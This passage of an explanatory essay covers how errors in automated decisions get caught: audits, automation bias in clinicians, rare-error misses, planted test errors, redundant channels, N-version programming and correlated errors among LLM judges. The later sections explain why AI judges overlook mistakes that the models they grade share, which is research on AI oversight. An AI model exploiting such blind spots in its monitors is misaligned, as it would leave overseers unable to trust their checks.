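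Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots people must check in a polling audit but only doubles it in a comparison audit. Like prediction-powered inference, a comparison audit uses the machine's reading of every record and needs people only to find out how often the machine is wrong.

Both methods need a list of where every ballot is stored. A comparison audit also needs the machine's reading of each individual ballot, which no federally certified system in the US reported in 2012. When Merced County, California, audited a city election in 2011, it scanned all 7,120 ballots, and a doctoral student wrote software to read the scans. The software found the same winners as the official count, with a margin of 2.7 per cent in the race for mayor. Auditors then compared 198 randomly chosen paper ballots with the software's readings, and all matched.

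Colorado now runs comparison audits in every county that counts votes by machine. The state began with a risk limit of 9 per cent and has reduced it to 3, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs*. Boulder County Elections announced that the state had assigned the county 289 ballots to audit after the June 2026 primary. The county's bipartisan teams found no discrepancies, according to *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026). By the rule of three, the machines probably misread no more than about 1 per cent of the county's ballots. At a 3 per cent risk limit, 289 matching ballots would be enough to confirm a county contest with a margin of about 2.5 per cent.

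Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026. It included the US Senate race, which James Talarico won by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026). Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to select the ballots. The former television correspondent Lara Logan called the audit "worse than useless" because it covers only a fraction of the votes (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026).

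The fraction of ballots checked matters very little. For a 12-point margin and a 5 per cent risk limit, a ballot-polling audit would need a little over 400 ballots on average, whether the state had one million ballots or ten million. Logan also wanted officials to investigate whether the voters were eligible, which examining anonymous ballots cannot show. Joe Oltmann, an activist who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, demanded a full hand count and the publication of every chain-of-custody record. Asking for the records is reasonable, since Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit might be "mere theater" without good evidence that the ballots are intact.

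Some states draw whole batches of ballots instead of single ballots. Batches are easier to find but take much more counting. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as all the ballots from 100 random precincts. For the 2024 election, officials in Pennsylvania counted 55 batches from 32 counties and found seven discrepancies, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*. After Georgia's primary runoff in June 2026, counties hand-counted 401 batches, and the results were more than 99.99 per cent consistent with the machine count, according to an official statement in The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

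In November 2026, Georgia also had a company check images of the ballots. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports that the company found discrepancies in 204 of 4.2 million. No county could examine that many ballots by hand, but a check of images can miss changes made to the images themselves. In an example from Jamroga and colleagues, software had altered 2 per cent of the scans. Comparing 289 random images with the paper originals, instead of one, would raise the chance of noticing from 2 to 99.7 per cent.

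## Do people who can check the records catch the errors?

A claims handler who checks 400 files will probably miss some of the wrong decisions. To catch one, she must have a legible scan of the invoice, open it to check the treatment date, and judge correctly what that date means for the claim. Suppose 95 per cent of the wrongly decided files contain a legible scan, she opens 75 per cent of those scans, and she judges 85 per cent of the ones she opens correctly. She then catches 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.85, or about 61 per cent, of the errors. Supplying the missing scans would raise this only to 64 per cent, but opening every available scan would raise it to 81 per cent.

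Some checkers have a good independent source but gain little from it. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second medical opinions, describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

Eye tracking can show whether people missed a target because they never looked at it or because they looked and misjudged it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 32 students to search screens of 24 shapes for a letter T or O hidden among similar-looking Ls and Qs. In the ordinary version of the task, the students found 68 per cent of the targets. They never looked at the target on 17.8 per cent of the screens that had one. On the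 remaining 14 per cent or so, they looked at it but answered that there was no target.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias can mislead people who have the record in front of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the product. They made its first 10 suggestions correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

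| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not predict what happens in a clinic, because a product that was wrong on 30 per cent of images would not stay in use for long. People might defer to a more accurate system more often or less often. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. But a trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found little harm from a model that was seldom wrong. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those 120 a pathologist did worse by adopting its error. This count excludes cases that the pathologist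 would have got wrong anyway.

Experience helps, but it is unclear how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. On some of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Thirty readings are too few to show that false marks don't affect experts, and the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

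Doctors can be misled by AI errors even after training in how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included such training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

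The averages cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the gap on the three with flawed advice was about 23 points. Some of that gap may not be due to deference, because the comparison group had correct advice on those cases. A third group with no advice would have shown how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice.

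Studies of whether a system's explanations help people catch its errors have had discouraging results. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the displayed diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

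### Rare errors are easier to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that people missed tools four times as often when the share of pictures containing one fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when these appear on 10 per cent of screens or fewer.

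The effect seems to apply to each kind of target separately. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer who is good at finding common mistakes may therefore overlook a new one.

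People may miss rare targets because they expect to find nothing and stop searching sooner, or because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 per cent of the time, and attributed misses of the rarer targets mainly to drifting attention.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women in breast screening. Screening misses perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of cancers, and Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that about half of these misses may happen because cancers are so rare. The estimate of half is extrapolated from experiments.

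Reading claims files is different from searching pictures, so the same percentages may not apply. But if the effect is similar, it will exaggerate a model's improvement. Suppose the insurer's error rate falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and the handler, who now rarely sees an error, catches 40 per cent of them instead of 80. The rate she reports falls from 4 to 0.2 per cent, so the model appears to have become 20 times better instead of 10.

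### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on a machine for long enough may become worse at the work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' adenoma detection rates before and after AI arrived at their centres. This rate is the share of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It was 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) before AI arrived and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards, in examinations that the doctors still did without AI.

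Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of that size. But the study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed at the same time. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* reports that detection in the examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent (186 of 734). That is also below the original rate of 28.4 per cent, as one would expect if heavier workloads or a different mix of patients had lowered detection both with and without AI. However, this drop is small enough to be due to chance.

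A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

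Both studies may be right. In the earlier one, the doctors used AI for some patients and worked without it for others during the same months. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might have worn off. Their trial also cannot rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and trainees would normally improve over two years, which could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but improvement over time could have hidden a loss there too.

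### Ways to improve the checking

In *blind review*, the handler decides the claim from the invoice and the contract, and records her answer, before she sees the model's decision, so it cannot influence hers. Whether this makes people more accurate is less certain. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs. But even if a blind judgement is no more accurate, it helps measure the model, because the handler's agreement is then evidence that the model is right. If she has already seen the model reject the claim, her agreement may only show that she trusted it.

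A second blind reader helps less than one might expect. Two readers who each catch 60 per cent of errors would together catch 84 per cent if their misses were unrelated. But Chen and Howe cite earlier work by Wolfe and others in which the second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. Breast Screen Victoria in Australia has two radiologists view each mammogram and a third settle any disagreement. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as inconclusive.

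Warnings can also reduce deference. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a coloured light based on the average judgement of three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the researchers inserted the errors, the three models may have recognised them more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share.

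Keeping some of the work fully manual gives people practice and the organisation a baseline for comparison. The amount needed is hard to judge. In the study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors still did 47 per cent of examinations without AI after it was introduced. If they did lose skill, that much manual work was not enough to prevent it. Even so, the manual examinations made the decline visible, since results with AI would have reflected both the doctors' ability and the machine's.

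Rotating reviewers lets an employer compare them. Suppose two handlers each read 400 files drawn at random from the same pool, and one reports errors in 2 per cent and the other in 6 per cent. The gap is unlikely to be chance, so at least one of them is probably misjudging claims, and a third person can read the files to find out which. If each handler had always covered her own region, the gap could have reflected a real difference between regions. Shorter turns might also limit mind wandering, but errors are just as rare for a fresh reviewer.

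People outside the organisation can catch what its reviewers miss, as the teacher in Lowell did with the essay scores. They know things that the file may not contain, and they have a reason to look closely. If only 2 per cent of the 1,500 people wrongly refused each month complained, the insurer would get 30 complaints a month, nearly all about treatment dates. Someone who sorted them by subject would probably notice the pattern, but someone who settled each one separately might not. Complaints would not reveal claims that the insurer wrongly paid, and they achieve little when the organisation insists that its system is right, as the Horizon case shows.

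#### Planting known errors

Many countries require airport security to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training.

Planted targets can also help people find real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T that appeared on 10 per cent of screens. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, and false alarms stayed rare. The extra trials worked equally well in one block or spread throughout the task.

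In another of their experiments, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. An insurer that plants only wrong dates may therefore make its handlers better at finding wrong dates but little better at finding other errors. A further experiment suggested that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the improvement.

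Chen and Howe tested whether planting targets is a better use of readers' time than reading everything twice. Each image had one initial reader instead of two, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. Readers took longer to decide that an image was clear, 22.8 seconds on average against 13.5 in the first experiment. In the second experiment, which used more realistic images, readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They were about as good at telling images with targets from those without as they were under double reading. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. Extra false alarms may be acceptable to an insurer if a second handler can dismiss them in a few minutes, but in breast screening each one can mean further tests for a healthy woman.

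### What a sample of 400 shows

Suppose the handler reads 400 randomly chosen decisions, of which 20, or 5 per cent, are wrong. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors and raises no false alarms, she reports 12, and the insurer estimates its error rate at 3 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin runs from 1.3 to 4.7 per cent, which excludes the true rate of 5 per cent. A larger sample would not correct the estimate. With 4,000 decisions she would report about 120 errors, and the margin would narrow to between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent, still centred on 3 per cent.

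The insurer can correct the estimate by measuring the share of errors she misses. It mixes 50 files with known wrong decisions into the 400 without telling her which, and keeps the planted files out of the payment system. If she catches 30 of the 50, her catch rate is 60 per cent, and the corrected error rate is 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 per cent. The margin widens to about 2 to 8 per cent because it now includes the uncertainty about her catch rate. Planting 200 errors instead of 50 would barely narrow it, since most of the uncertainty comes from having found only 12 real errors.

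A handler who sometimes marks sound decisions as wrong needs a further correction. Let *q* be the share of real files she marks as wrong, *s* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of sound decisions she wrongly marks. Then the true error rate is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If *f* is 1 per cent, she would mark the 12 real errors and about 4 of the 380 sound decisions, so *q* is 4 per cent. The formula gives 0.03 ÷ 0.59, or about 5 per cent. To measure *f*, the insurer also has to plant files that other people have confirmed to be sound.

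The same correction applies when she finds no errors. If she checks 400 files and finds none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 per cent on the error rate. If she catches only 60 per cent of errors, that limit rises to 1.25 per cent.

These corrections are accurate only if she catches planted and real errors equally often. If the planted errors are so obvious that she catches 90 per cent of them, the insurer will correct its 3 per cent figure only to 3.3 per cent. Planting errors also leads her to expect more of them, because the 50 planted files raise the share with an error from 5 per cent to about 16 per cent (70 of 450). If the insurer measures her catch rate once and then stops planting errors, the rate may fall, which would make the old correction too small.

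Planted errors can only measure how well a reviewer finds the kinds of mistakes somebody has thought of. If she is working from last year's contract and does not know that the current one covers physiotherapy, she will approve every wrongful rejection of a physiotherapy claim, even if she catches all 50 planted date errors.

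## When does a second channel reveal a hidden fault?

A claims handler who still uses last year's contract may not notice her mistakes until a colleague with the current one judges the same claims. If their answers differ, at least one of them is wrong, and somebody has to check the contract to find out which. If both had last year's contract, they would agree and notice nothing. Engineers call each separate route to an answer a *channel*, and the same logic applies to programs and instruments.

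Some systems can respond safely to a disagreement without knowing which channel is wrong. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two such systems, each using two separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, the programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew can fly on and land without it. Near Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

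A system that has to keep working needs at least three channels, so that it can follow the majority. If each channel is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three channels err independently, each with probability *p*, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time when *p* is 10 per cent. When *p* is 60 per cent, the majority is wrong 64.8 per cent of the time, so voting makes the result worse. If two of three handlers have last year's contract, they outvote the one who is right, just as an aircraft's computers can outvote a correct sensor. The system also has to report each disagreement. If it overrules a faulty channel without reporting it, nobody repairs that channel, and the next fault may leave one good channel against two bad ones.

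### Faults that wait for an emergency

Comparing channels works only while they are producing output. A valve that should shut off the gas when the pressure gets too high may not need to close for years. If it has rusted open, it looks the same as a working valve, so comparing two such valves won't show whether either has rusted.

Detecting hidden faults is a central problem in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. According to course notes from the Norwegian university NTNU, the standard calls a failure "dangerous detected" if a built-in self-test finds it and raises an alarm. A failure is "dangerous undetected" if it stays hidden until an emergency or a *proof test*, in which somebody operates the safety function to see whether it works.

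Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and *T* the number of hours between proof tests. The chance that a valve fails during one interval is about λ*T*. On average, the failure happens halfway through, so the valve is out of order for half the interval. The average probability that it fails when needed is therefore about

λ*T*/2.

Now add a second valve on the same pipe, so that either one can stop the gas. The gas keeps flowing only if both have failed, which has a probability of about (λ*T*)² per interval. As Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, show, the time from the second failure to the next test averages *T*/3, which gives (λ*T*)²/3. But some failures hit both valves at once, for instance because the same dirt jams them. If β is the share of failures with a common cause, the result is about

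((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists the standard's full formulas, which also account for repair times and for failures that self-tests detect. The table uses the simplified versions, with λ set to one failure per million hours.

| Arrangement | Yearly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.00037 |
| Two channels, both needed | 0.0088 | 0.00073 |
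| Two channels, either suffices, β = 0 | 0.000026 | 0.00000018 |
| Two channels, either suffices, β = 5% | 0.00024 | 0.000018 |
| Three channels, any two suffice, β = 5% | 0.00029 | 0.000019 |

With yearly tests and no common causes, the second valve would make the system about 170 times safer. With β at 5 per cent, the second valve makes it 18 times safer, and the common cause accounts for about 90 per cent of the remaining risk. A third valve of the same kind, with any one of the three able to stop the gas, would lower that risk only from 0.00024 to 0.00022. Designers often use three channels for a different reason. If two of the three must agree to trigger a shutdown, a single faulty sensor cannot shut down the plant and a single dead one cannot prevent a shutdown. Nuclear reactors use this kind of voting.

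IEC 61508 grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. For functions that are rarely needed, SIL 3 requires a failure probability below 0.001, and SIL 4 requires one below 0.0001. An engineer who assumed the two valves were independent would place them in the SIL 4 range, when they are actually in the SIL 3 range once the common cause is included.

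The 5 per cent value of β is an assumption, and the result is nearly proportional to it. The yearly figure is 0.00046 if β is 10 per cent and 0.00011 if it is 2 per cent. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* covers several methods of estimating β for a particular plant.

Monthly tests make one valve 12 times safer than yearly tests do, and two valves about 13 times safer. With two valves, the risk from unrelated double failures falls by a factor of 144, but the risk from common causes falls only by a factor of 12. One valve with monthly tests is nearly as safe as two with yearly tests, so testing more often can reduce risk nearly as much as adding equipment.

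These figures assume that the test reveals every fault. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula for an incomplete test. If the test can reveal a share *C* of the faults, and the others stay hidden for the equipment's whole lifetime *L*, the probability for one channel is

*C*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*L*/2.

With *C* at 90 per cent and a lifetime of 20 years, yearly tests give 0.013, about three times the figure for a complete test. Monthly tests reduce this only to 0.009, because they miss the same faults as yearly tests. For example, operating a valve more often will not reveal that it leaks when closed if nobody measures the flow.

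The insurer could run a proof test too. Each month, an employee could enter an invented claim in a clinic's billing software, with a treatment date just before the end of the patient's cover, and check whether the model accepts it. After the update of 1 March, the model would have rejected the claim, so the insurer would have detected the fault within a month instead of six. But if the employee typed the claim directly into the insurer's database, the claim would bypass the faulty software and the test would miss the fault.

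### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes from the start, whereas two identical valves usually wear out at different times. The proposed remedy, *N-version programming*, has several people or teams write programs from the same specification and selects the output by vote. Its promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference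 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults had little to do with shared teaching, since they appeared at both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled only one of the two ways this can happen. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the common faults.

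The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the paper, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misrepresenting it.

Voting would still have reduced failures by a factor of 19. According to the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. In a group of three programs, a majority would have failed on about 37 tests, averaged across all 2,925 possible groups. If the programs had failed independently, that average would have been about 1. The experiment therefore counts against the reliability calculations for N-version programming more than against the method itself, and Knight and Leveson said much the same.

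### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why people who never speak to each other can produce programs that fail together. Let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. The average of θ over all inputs is the chance that one randomly chosen program fails. For two programs,

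P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Two programs written by different programmers fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard. The excess equals the variance, across inputs, of the probability that a program fails. Suppose half of all programmers make a mistake on the same 1 per cent of inputs, and nobody makes one on the rest. A program then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs on average. Independence predicts that two programs will both fail on 1 input in 40,000, but they both fail on 1 in 400.

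Eckhardt and Lee had no data, so they invented numbers for an example in which most inputs cause no failures and the hardest cause 10 per cent of programs to fail. A vote among five programs reduced the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs instead of five. In their model, adding programs also makes the vote less reliable on any input that more than half of programmers get wrong. If 60 per cent get an input wrong, a vote of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time and a vote of five 68 per cent.

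*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, and finds that using different methods makes joint failures less likely. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, the covariance of θ_A and θ_B replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be negative. In the insurer's case, a program that reads the database fails on claims with a faulty date field, and one that reads scanned invoices fails on illegible scans. If these are mostly different claims, the two programs will rarely fail together.

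*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Knight and Leveson suggested that this could happen because ordinary testing may catch one-off slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

An operator also cannot easily prove that two very reliable programs are independent, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If each program fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both should fail together on one input in 100 million. By the rule of three, the operator would need to run 300 million tests without a joint failure to show that joint failures are no more common than this.

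### Programs written by AI models

Separate programs used to be expensive because each needed its own programmers. Language models have made them cheap, which allowed Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) to repeat the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents based on 23 models, each of which wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

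Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using a different language or agent often made no difference. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same tests.

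Voting lowered the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues take this as support for Hatton's argument that several versions can be worthwhile even when they are not independent. However, one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups of three. Voting worked well against the one bad program but was much less effective against the shared mistake.

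Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

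### AI models as judges

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another's answers. If both models make the same mistake, the judge marks a wrong answer as right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this could happen, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more plausible than others, but a judge that chooses the same wrong option still misses the error.

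Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, this inflated the scores of less accurate models. It also lowered the scores of models more accurate than the one used for marking, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions that model had got wrong.

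Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, they should agree on 82 per cent if their errors are independent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of each model's confidence.

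All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the models' actual accuracy. In one case, a Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51 to 41 per cent. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and newer models have replaced those in the study.

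#### How many opinions are in a panel?

Using several judges is an obvious response. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel of *k* is worth. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

Nine models from seven families had a correlation (ρ) of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or 2.6. The correlation limits the benefit of extra judges much as β limits the benefit of extra valves.

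Kohli's judges had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items, almost the same as its best member. If the judges had erred independently, it would have been right on about 94 per cent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. Answers were marked against the majority view of 100 people, who were sometimes almost evenly divided, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

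Panels can still be better than single judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI to label products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped the panel more than adding a new prompt.

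Using judges from different suppliers did not help much in a test of the newest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller and much less accurate judges had an error correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to between 3 and 4 independent judges.

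Ignoring such correlations can make weak evidence look strong. If ten judges each compare two systems on the same 100 questions, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference between the systems, but a test that treated each question as one observation did not.

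Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 judges. Hossain and colleagues write that the mixed panel also voted most accurately, but their results show this on only one of two datasets. On the other dataset, the mixed panel was right on 91.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. Effective size measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how often each judge is wrong.

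The best second judge therefore depends on how many disagreements people have time to resolve. If a leading model gets 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the average accuracies and correlations in the study imply that a second leading model would disagree with it about 65 times, and about 32 of those disagreements would involve one of the errors. A small model would expose about 44 of the errors, but it would disagree about 350 times, mostly because it was wrong itself. With either second model, at least 36 of the errors would produce no disagreement, and someone would have to compare the decisions with the source records to find them.

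## How do aircraft check their own instruments?

Airliners use several channels at once for measurements critical to flight, such as airspeed and angle of attack. *Airspeed* is the aircraft's speed relative to the surrounding air. A forward-facing tube called a pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and a computer compares this with the pressure at small holes in the side of the fuselage. The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the air meets the wing. A small vane near the nose measures it by turning with the airflow. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift.

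An Airbus A330 has three pitot probes, three vanes and three air data computers. One set supplies the captain's display, another supplies the co-pilot's, and the third is a standby. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three airspeeds. If the readings are 270, 272 and 190 knots, they use 270, so the bad reading does no harm. They also reject the 190 because it is too far from the other two, then use the average of those two. If the remaining two later differ too much, the computers reject both.

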